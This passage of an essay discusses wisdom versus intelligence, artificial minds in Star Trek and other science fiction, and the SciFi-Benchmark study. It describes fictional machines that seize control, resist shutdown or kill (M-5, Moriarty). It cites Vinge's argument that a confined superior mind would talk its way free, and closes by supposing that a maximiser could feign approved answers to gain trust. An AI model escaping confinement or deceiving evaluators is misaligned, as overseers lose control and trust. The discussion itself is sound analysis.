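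Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would do all this anyway, because long-term effects and other people's interests matter to almost any goal. Chang replies that a paperclip maximiser can reason perfectly without ever asking whether paperclips are worth making, and that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from goals. In both replies, Chang uses "intelligence" to mean instrumental intelligence, so they would not persuade Müller and Cannon.

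The coding agent is also a doubtful example of intelligence without wisdom. Whoever asked it to tidy the code surely wanted the code to keep working, and a more intelligent agent would have realised that.

### Is wisdom a cognitive field?

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor objects to calling machines "superhuman" just because they perform tasks well. She recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. Bengio asked in return whether she doubted that her brain was a machine, and why silicon could not perform the same computations. That is a good reply to someone who thinks machines could never have these capacities, but Vallor was objecting to using the word for machines that lack them.

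Her objection works well against narrow definitions such as the one in OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI by performance at "most economically valuable work" and so leaves out things such as comforting a bereaved friend. Her objection works less well against Bostrom's definition, which already covers social skills and, in its 1998 wording, general wisdom.

Even Bostrom's definition covers only performance. A father playing with his daughter isn't trying to entertain her as much as possible, and a machine that amused her more would not be a better father. Vallor can fairly say that what the definition omits matters more than most of what tests measure, but a machine that lacked it might be just as capable.

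Whether wisdom is a kind of performance depends on what the word means. In his 2014 book, Bostrom suggests thinking of wisdom as the ability "to get the important things approximately right". If "important" means important for the agent's own goals, a paperclip maximiser could be extremely wise, which is not what people normally mean by the word. If importance is judged by some other standard, a wise mind has to know that standard, and may also have to care about it.

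People too can know things without caring about them. In 2014 the psychologists Igor Grossmann and Ethan Kross asked people to think about a partner's infidelity, either as their own problem or as a friend's. The researchers rated how far participants recognised the limits of their knowledge and considered other points of view. Participants reasoned more wisely about the friend's problem than about their own. Grossmann and Kross called this "Solomon's paradox", after the biblical king who judged other people's disputes wisely but managed his own life badly.

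This kind of judgement is a cognitive skill, so a superintelligence should be far better at it than people are. But living wisely also requires some motivation to follow one's own judgement, which raises the same problem as moral motivation. A paperclip maximiser might advise a family on whether to sell its farm better than any grandparent could, if doing so helped it make more paperclips, and never apply that judgement to its own goal. Refusing to call such a machine a superintelligence because it isn't truly wise would make every superintelligence wise by definition, but it wouldn't make the machine any less dangerous.

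## How do Star Trek and other fiction picture minds beyond ours?

Hardly any of *Star Trek*'s artificial characters are superintelligent by Bostrom's definition. Most calculate far better than people but understand people badly, and the human crew usually wins by exploiting a weakness like this. Superintelligent characters are rare partly because a mind that could outthink everyone would soon end the story, and partly because writers can't write down thoughts they can't have. Stories about superior minds are therefore poor forecasts, but some work well as thought experiments about intelligence, values and rights.

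*Star Trek* began on American television in 1966 and has continued through many series and films. Its heroes are mostly the crews of starships that belong to an organisation called Starfleet, and several of these ships are named *Enterprise*.

### Data

Data, an android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation* (1987–1994), is the franchise's fullest portrait of an artificial mind. According to Memory Alpha, a fan-maintained encyclopedia, he can store 800 quadrillion bits (100 petabytes) and carry out 60 trillion operations a second. He graduated from Starfleet Academy with honours, though other students played practical jokes on him. He always tries to become more human, but his attempts at humour and romance fail, and he has trouble with contractions such as "can't".

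Data's speed must have sounded enormous in 1989, when the fastest supercomputers managed roughly ten billion operations a second. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026), a single Rubin chip now performs 50,000 trillion operations a second. That is more than 800 times Data's speed.

That figure is for very short, 4-bit numbers, and the script doesn't specify what kind of operation Data performs. The trade publication R&D World warns that comparing speeds for 8-bit and 64-bit numbers is "fundamentally misleading". But NVIDIA's specifications for a data centre with 40,000 of these chips imply that each chip is still about 67 times as fast as Data with 16-bit numbers. The whole data centre, however, has 12 petabytes of fast memory, about an eighth as much memory as Data has.

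Data may be slower than the people around him, since Moravec's rough estimate of the human brain's speed is higher than Data's speed, and Bostrom's estimate is higher still. The writers seem to have chosen a number that sounded large without working out what a mind would need.

The writers also assumed that calculation is easy for a machine and that jokes and intuition are hard. In "Conundrum" (1992), the ship's counsellor beats Data at three-dimensional chess and tells him that the game takes intuition. Five years later, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion mainly by calculating. The strengths and weaknesses of today's language models are almost the opposite of Data's. They chat and use contractions easily, but in *Humanity's First Exam* most of their mistakes came from misreading pictures.

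### A hearing about Data's rights

In "The Measure of a Man", which first aired on February 13, 1989, the scientist Bruce Maddox wants to take Data apart to learn how to build more androids like him. Data thinks the procedure is unsafe and resigns from Starfleet. Maddox argues that Data is property and cannot resign, just as the ship's computer cannot refuse a refit. At a hearing before the judge Phillipa Louvois, the *Enterprise*'s captain, Jean-Luc Picard, represents Data. Data's friend William Riker has to argue against him, and does so by removing Data's hand and switching him off.

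Maddox says that a sentient being must have intelligence, self-awareness and consciousness. Picard shows that Data has the first two, as DeCandido (2011) recounts in a review of the episode for Tor.com. Maddox concedes that Data can learn and cope with new situations. To show that Data is self-aware, Picard asks him what he is doing, and Data answers that he is taking part in a hearing that will decide his rights and perhaps whether he lives.

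Picard argues that if Data were conscious and Starfleet built thousands of copies of him, it would have created a race of slaves. He doesn't try to prove that Data is conscious. Louvois rules that Data is not Starfleet's property and has the right to choose, though she admits that she doesn't know whether he has a soul.

Picard's evidence that Data is self-aware is weaker than it looks, because a language model that has read many people describing their situations could describe its own in much the same words as Data. His argument about slavery is stronger because it doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. Wrongly freeing Data would delay Maddox's research, but if Louvois wrongly hands him over, Starfleet may enslave thousands of beings who can suffer.

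The philosopher Ned Block has used Data to explain why it is so hard to tell whether such a being is conscious. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* summarises his argument that people have grounds to think other people are conscious because their brains work in the same way. Data acts like a person but has none of that machinery, so his behaviour doesn't settle whether he is conscious. The law in the story doesn't settle it either. Memory Alpha notes that Louvois ruled only on ownership and choice and never declared Data sentient. In a later episode, Picard warns Data that a court-martial could end with technicians stripping him down to his wires.

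### Lore and the ethical subroutines

Data's inventor first built Lore, an android of much the same design who betrays the inventor's colony and tries to seize the *Enterprise*. The brothers seem to illustrate the orthogonality thesis, since they have similar abilities and opposite goals. But they show only that scriptwriters could imagine such a pair, which isn't evidence for the thesis. The comparison is also imperfect, because Lore has emotions from the start and Data doesn't.

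*Star Trek* often attributes the difference between good and bad machines to "ethical subroutines", the parts of an artificial being's program that give it a sense of right and wrong. In "Descent" (1993), Lore disables Data's subroutines, and Data performs dangerous experiments on his best friend, the engineer Geordi La Forge. In "Equinox" (1999), an episode of *Star Trek: Voyager*, a rival captain deletes the subroutines of the Doctor, the ship's holographic physician. The Doctor, still as skilled a surgeon as before, starts an operation that will damage a colleague's brain, and sings while he works.

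In these stories, someone can disconnect a mind's values without affecting the rest of it. "Descent" is a poor test of that idea because the lost subroutines may not be what made Data cruel. Lore also feeds him anger and resentment, and Grech and colleagues note that Data can then remember only the bad in his friendships.

Another *Voyager* episode, "Latent Image" (1999), presents values very differently. Two crew members with equal chances of survival are dying, and the Doctor has time to save only one. He saves his friend, then goes over the decision again and again until he can no longer work. The captain, Kathryn Janeway, says that his ethical and cognitive subroutines have formed a feedback loop, and erases his memory of the event. When he finds out, she restores the memory and he breaks down again. His conscience seems to be involved in how he thinks. If it were a separate part, Janeway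 could have switched it off and kept a working surgeon.

Real language models are closer to what "Latent Image" depicts. Developers can't find a part labelled "ethics" and delete it. When Betley and colleagues retrained a model on insecure code, it behaved worse on many unrelated subjects.

Grech and colleagues conclude that ethical subroutines may be vital to humanity's survival and that designers must build them in rigidly. Their own examples suggest a problem, since anyone who can access the inner workings of Data or the Doctor can remove these subroutines. Vinge raised another problem in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than unrestricted ones, so competition would favour the dangerous models.

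Grech and colleagues also compare Data's ethics to the Three Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbid a robot to harm a human and require it to obey orders and protect itself, in that order of priority. Data's ethics leave him more freedom. In "The Most Toys" (1990), he concludes that he must shoot an unarmed murderer who is holding him captive, and seems to pull the trigger just as his ship beams him away.

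### An opponent capable of defeating Data

The *Enterprise* has a holodeck, a room where the computer simulates places and people. In "Elementary, Dear Data" (1988), Data plays Sherlock Holmes there but solves every mystery immediately because he has memorised the stories. La Forge therefore asks the computer for a mystery with an opponent "capable of defeating Data", according to Swapna Krishna's *Who is Professor James Moriarty?* on the official *Star Trek* site. Because he says Data instead of Holmes, the computer gives Holmes's enemy, Professor Moriarty, the ability to outwit an android.

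Moriarty soon works out that his London isn't real. According to Memory Alpha, he notices the crew summoning a control panel, summons it himself, and learns enough from the computer to draw the ship and make the real one shake. But he loses interest in crime and wants to go on existing. He hands back control when Picard promises to look for a way for him to leave the holodeck.

La Forge specified an ability but no goals or limits. He was lucky, because this Moriarty examines the goals his author gave him and drops them, as Müller and Cannon think a reflective mind could. Lore never does this, so *Star Trek* has no single view of how intelligence affects values.

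Krishna says Moriarty can outthink Data because Moriarty is conscious. The show's writers may have had that in mind, but chess programs beat people without any sign of being conscious.

If the ship's computer can make a mind cleverer than Data within seconds, the crew could ask it for one capable of defeating any enemy they meet, but the series never explores this possibility. By Bostrom's idea of "indirect reach", a system that can build a superior mind on request can eventually do whatever that mind can do.

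Moriarty returns in "Ship in a Bottle" (1993) and traps Picard and Data in a simulated *Enterprise* that they take for the real one. They escape by playing the same trick on him, and he doesn't recognize it. He believes he has left in a shuttle, but he spends the rest of his life inside a memory module. Vinge, by contrast, argued in the same year that confining a superior mind would not work. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did, and said that the prisoner would eventually give "helpful advice" that led to freedom.

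### M-5, V'Ger and the Borg

In the original *Star Trek* series (1966–1969), several computers rule people or threaten to destroy them. Hipple (2020), in *Encounters with Emergent Deities*, reads them as stand-ins for gods. Landru, for example, has governed a placid society for at least 6,000 years, and Vaal controls the weather for villagers who feed and worship it. On Hipple's reading, these episodes are mainly about people's readiness to submit to anything powerful, so their writers had little need to work out how such a machine would think.

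In Star Trek, Captain James Kirk defeats some machines by arguing with them. He persuades Landru that it is harming the people it was supposed to protect, and it destroys itself. Nomad, a space probe, sterilises whatever it finds imperfect, and it blows up after Kirk shows that it has made mistakes too. Nomad's response is consistent, since its goal applies to itself. But a mind far better than Kirk's should have noticed the problem before he did, and an agent can usually correct a mistake once it finds one.

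The computer M-5, in "The Ultimate Computer" (1968), inherits its flaws from its designer, Richard Daystrom, who became famous in his twenties and has spent decades trying to repeat his success. He copies the patterns of his mind into M-5, which takes command of the *Enterprise* for a war game. M-5 treats the exercise as a real attack and kills hundreds of people on other ships. It fights to survive much as Daystrom fights for his reputation. It also has his conscience, and when Kirk gets it to state that the penalty for murder is death, it shuts itself down. The episode assumes that a mind copied from a person will have that person's virtues as well as his faults.

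In *Star Trek: The Motion Picture* (1979), a twentieth-century probe called Voyager 6 returns to Earth after three centuries as V'Ger. A civilisation of machines has rebuilt it inside a gigantic ship. According to one character, it has gathered so much knowledge that it has reached the limits of the universe. It wants to join with its creator, but it regards people as an infestation of "carbon units" and hasn't realised that they made it. It also has its own name wrong, because it has never cleaned off the dirt that covers the middle letters of "Voyager" on its nameplate.

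In *Star Trek: The Motion Picture*, V'Ger's knowledge doesn't give it a purpose, which fits Hume's view that beliefs alone don't produce desires. V'Ger gains a purpose by merging with a human being. But Hume's view gives no reason to think that purposes have to come from people, and a paperclip maximiser would have one without merging with anyone.

The Borg, who first appear in 1989, are a collective mind made of living beings with mechanical implants. They capture other species and absorb what they know, and all members share their thoughts. Bostrom's collective superintelligence also combines many minds, but the Borg are poor at research. In "Scorpion" (1997), they meet an enemy they cannot absorb, and they do not know how to fight it until *Voyager*'s crew designs a weapon. In "The Best of Both Worlds" (1990), they capture Picard and connect him to the collective. His crew rescues him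 while he is still connected, and Data uses the link to make the Borg on the attacking ship fall asleep.

### Which of them are superintelligent?

By Bostrom's definition, none of these five qualifies, because each has at least one serious weakness:

| Character | Far above people at | Weak at | How its story ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Memory and calculation | Humour and intuition | He stays a loyal officer |
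| Moriarty | Deception and seizing control of computers | Noticing that he is in a simulation | He lives in a simulation |
| M-5 | Fighting with starships | Telling an exercise from a war | Guilt makes it shut down |
| V'Ger | Knowledge of the universe | Understanding people | It merges with a man |
| The Borg | Pooled knowledge and engineering | Original research | The attackers obey a command to sleep |

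A better candidate is Reginald Barclay, a shy human engineer whose brain is changed by an alien probe in "The Nth Degree" (1991). He becomes a gifted actor, debates physics with a simulated Albert Einstein, wires himself into the ship's computer and takes the *Enterprise* tens of thousands of light-years in moments. Bostrom's definition allows for an altered human brain, and Barclay improves socially as well as technically. Nobody outwits him, but the aliens who changed him turn out to be friendly and return him to normal by the end of the episode.

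A weekly series needs endings like this. If Barclay had kept his abilities, he could have solved the crew's problem in the opening minutes of every later episode. A hostile superintelligence would be even harder to use, because the captain has to survive until the next episode. Viewers also have to understand how the crew won, so the machine needs a weakness that someone can explain in a sentence or two. A blind spot about feelings is ideal, since it gives the human characters something only they can contribute. These are good reasons to write the episodes this way, but they aren't evidence about whether a real superintelligence would have such a weakness.

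### Why writers have trouble with superior minds

Vinge ran into this problem as a teenager. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls planning a story in 1962 about the first man to have his mind linked directly to a computer, after experiments on chimpanzees. His younger sister said the plot sounded dull except for the chimpanzee, so he wrote that part as "Bookworm, Run!" and put off the "important story" about the man.

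The chimpanzee, Norman, can look up nearly anything in the US government's files. But he thinks like a frightened child who reads adventure novels, and the facts overwhelm him. When he tries to remember a password, he gets a treatise on codes. Vinge could write Norman because Norman's thinking was simpler than Vinge's own.

John W. Campbell, the magazine editor who bought that story, turned down the one about the man. According to *YouCannotWriteThatStory*, a page on a personal website, he said, "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!"

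Campbell was exaggerating a little, because a writer has advantages over a character. A novelist can spend 500 hours on a plan the character thinks of in three minutes, which makes the character seem 10,000 times as fast. The novelist also decides the answer before planting the clues. These methods can make a character much quicker than the author, but they can't give the character an idea the author could never have had. Vinge called a mind that is merely faster "weakly superhuman". He thought most speculation about superintelligence described such minds, and fiction may be part of the reason.

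By the 1990s, the problem extended to whole imagined worlds. Vinge wrote in 1993 that writers of technically careful science fiction felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now they expected superhuman minds to arrive long before even an empire of planets, and they couldn't describe what would follow. In a 2012 lecture that Hipple quotes, Vinge added that leaving out superhuman minds is also a problem, because many readers no longer find such a future realistic.

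In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, Vinge listed the ways an author can still write about "human-size characters" despite the prospect of superhuman minds. The author can suppose that such minds haven't arrived yet, keep them offstage, restrict them in some way, or have a great disaster set technology back. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge himself divided the galaxy into zones with different natural laws, so that advanced minds can exist only in the outer ones.

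### Lem, Banks and Chiang

Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV* (1981) centres on a superior mind, a computer that the US military builds to plan wars. Its designers try to keep its values fixed, and the "E" in GOLEM stands for "ethically stabilized". As the computer becomes more intelligent, it loses interest in strategy and refuses to work for the generals. It lectures scientists instead, and eventually falls silent.

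Lem presents the book as a set of lectures, with an introduction and afterword by human scholars who admit that they don't fully understand Golem. Golem explains that it has to simplify its thoughts and put on a personality to talk to people. That lets Lem suggest a greater mind behind the lectures without showing it. But the philosophy in them is still Lem's own, and a patient human reader can understand much of it.

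In Iain M. Banks's novels about the Culture, which began with *Consider Phlebas* (1987), machines called Minds run a rich and peaceful galactic society. A single Mind can look after billions of people and talk to thousands of them at once. The Minds could do nearly everything themselves, but they like people. The novels mostly follow humans and smaller machines on distant missions where no Mind can take over, which gives the human characters something to do. In *Excession* (1996), the Minds talk to one another at length, and they sound like very witty people. The Culture is an attractive picture of superintelligence with good values, though Banks says little about how its founders made sure the Minds would have those values.

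Ted Chiang takes the greatest risk in "Understand" (1991) because his superintelligent character narrates the story. After Leon suffers brain damage in an accident, an experimental hormone makes him far more intelligent than any other person. Chiang describes the form of Leon's thoughts but leaves out their content. For example, Leon says he is designing a language that could express everything he knows, but readers never see a sentence of it.

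Leon then discovers Reynolds, another patient with the same abilities. Leon wants only to understand more and cares little about ordinary people, while Reynolds wants to save the world. Each understands the other's goal perfectly, and neither changes his mind. Reynolds wins by destroying Leon's mind with a single spoken word. Chiang's two minds agree on the facts but still fight to the death over what to do, as the orthogonality thesis would predict. *Golem XIV* suggests the opposite, since Golem's goals change as its intelligence grows.

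### Can fiction count as evidence?

Yudkowsky says that when he brings up advanced AI, more than half the time the first reply mentions the *Terminator* or *Matrix* films or Asimov's robots. In his October 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, he argues that such stories should not influence what anyone expects.

One of his reasons is that authors choose events that entertain. He quotes Bostrom's remark that nobody makes films in which humanity suddenly goes extinct without warning. Such an extinction could be much more likely than a war in which human heroes defeat robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

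He also points out that a novelist has to specify what happens, while a forecaster can say "I don't know". If a plot depends on 20 independent details, each with an even chance of coming true, the chance that they all do is less than one in a million. Someone who asks whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has already singled out one such plot without any evidence for it.

Few people literally believe the films. Yudkowsky notes that nobody hid in a fallout shelter on the date of the nuclear war in *Terminator*, but he complains that people still treat the stories as historical cases. Viewers who have seen a few Borg may assume that anyone with a brain implant would be cold and walk heavily. Yudkowsky has made the same mistake. When someone cited a weak superhuman character from one of Vinge's novels, he objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was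 arguing about a fictional man's abilities.

The warning holds for forecasts, but philosophers also rely on invented cases. Searle's Chinese room and the paperclip maximiser are both very short stories. Hipple argues that science fiction already contains many thought experiments about advanced AI, and that scholars could benefit from them. A story can show what a concept allows or test whether a principle gives acceptable results, even though it can't show that something is likely.

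The Star Trek episode "The Measure of a Man" is a good test of viewers' intuitions about artificial minds, even though there has never been an android like Data. Maddox points out that nobody would let the ship's computer refuse a refit, and asks why Data should be different. Viewers can ask themselves whether they would still side with Data if he looked like a filing cabinet. If they would not, his face has influenced them more than his intelligence or self-awareness has.

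Other stories are weaker as thought experiments because the author just asserts the point in question. "Descent" can't show that someone could remove a mind's values and leave its abilities intact, since the writers only had to say that Lore had done it. Searle's example is easier to check because it is a few sentences long and a reader can question each assumption. A two-hour film makes hundreds of assumptions, and its music also influences whom the audience fears.

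### Testing an AI model on science fiction

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used fiction more systematically. They asked a language model to list works in which an AI or robot makes an important decision, and it produced 824, including films, novels and some non-fiction. The model then described the key moments from memory and added better and worse choices the character could have made. This gave 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

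People judged only a small sample, covering 51 questions from six sources, which included *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but not *Star Trek*. Three raters marked each answer as desirable or undesirable, and the main results use the 189 answers on which they all agreed. The researchers compared these ratings with the decisions in the original stories and with the judgements of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model. In some tests they gave Gemini a "constitution", or list of rules, and in some they also told it to swap the meanings of good and bad.

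| Source of the decisions | Agreement with the raters | Agreement after the instruction to swap good and bad |
|---|---|---|
| Characters in the original works | 21.2% | Not applicable |
| Random choice | 52.4% | 51.3% |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Gemini with the Three Laws after one automatic revision | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Gemini with 128 rules drawn from science fiction, after ten revisions | 91.5% | 92.3% |

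The fictional characters score low mostly because plots need conflict, and a computer that opens the airlock when asked creates none. The gap between 79.4% and 95.8% is only 31 answers, and part of it may come from the wording. Gemini had to judge whether an answer was desirable when it had no rules, but only whether the answer broke a rule when it had them, which is easier. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge this problem, as well as the small number of raters (three) and the model's earlier exposure to the stories.

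Sermanet and colleagues also had a model label the reasons for bad decisions in 783 of the works. The most common was misinterpreting instructions, at 14.8%, followed by "utilitarian calculation", at 14.6%. Self-preservation accounted for only 5.1%. Since modern models rarely misunderstand instructions in such an obvious way, they argue that an AI with broad abilities would also have common sense and would be unlikely to turn people into paperclips. They suggest that their data challenge the orthogonality thesis.

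That conclusion depends on a misreading of the paperclip story. Sermanet and colleagues describe a machine that misunderstands what its makers meant, but Bostrom's machine could understand them perfectly and still want paperclips. Their test measures whether a model can pick out the answers people approve of, and a paperclip maximiser that needed people's trust would have good reason to pick the same ones.
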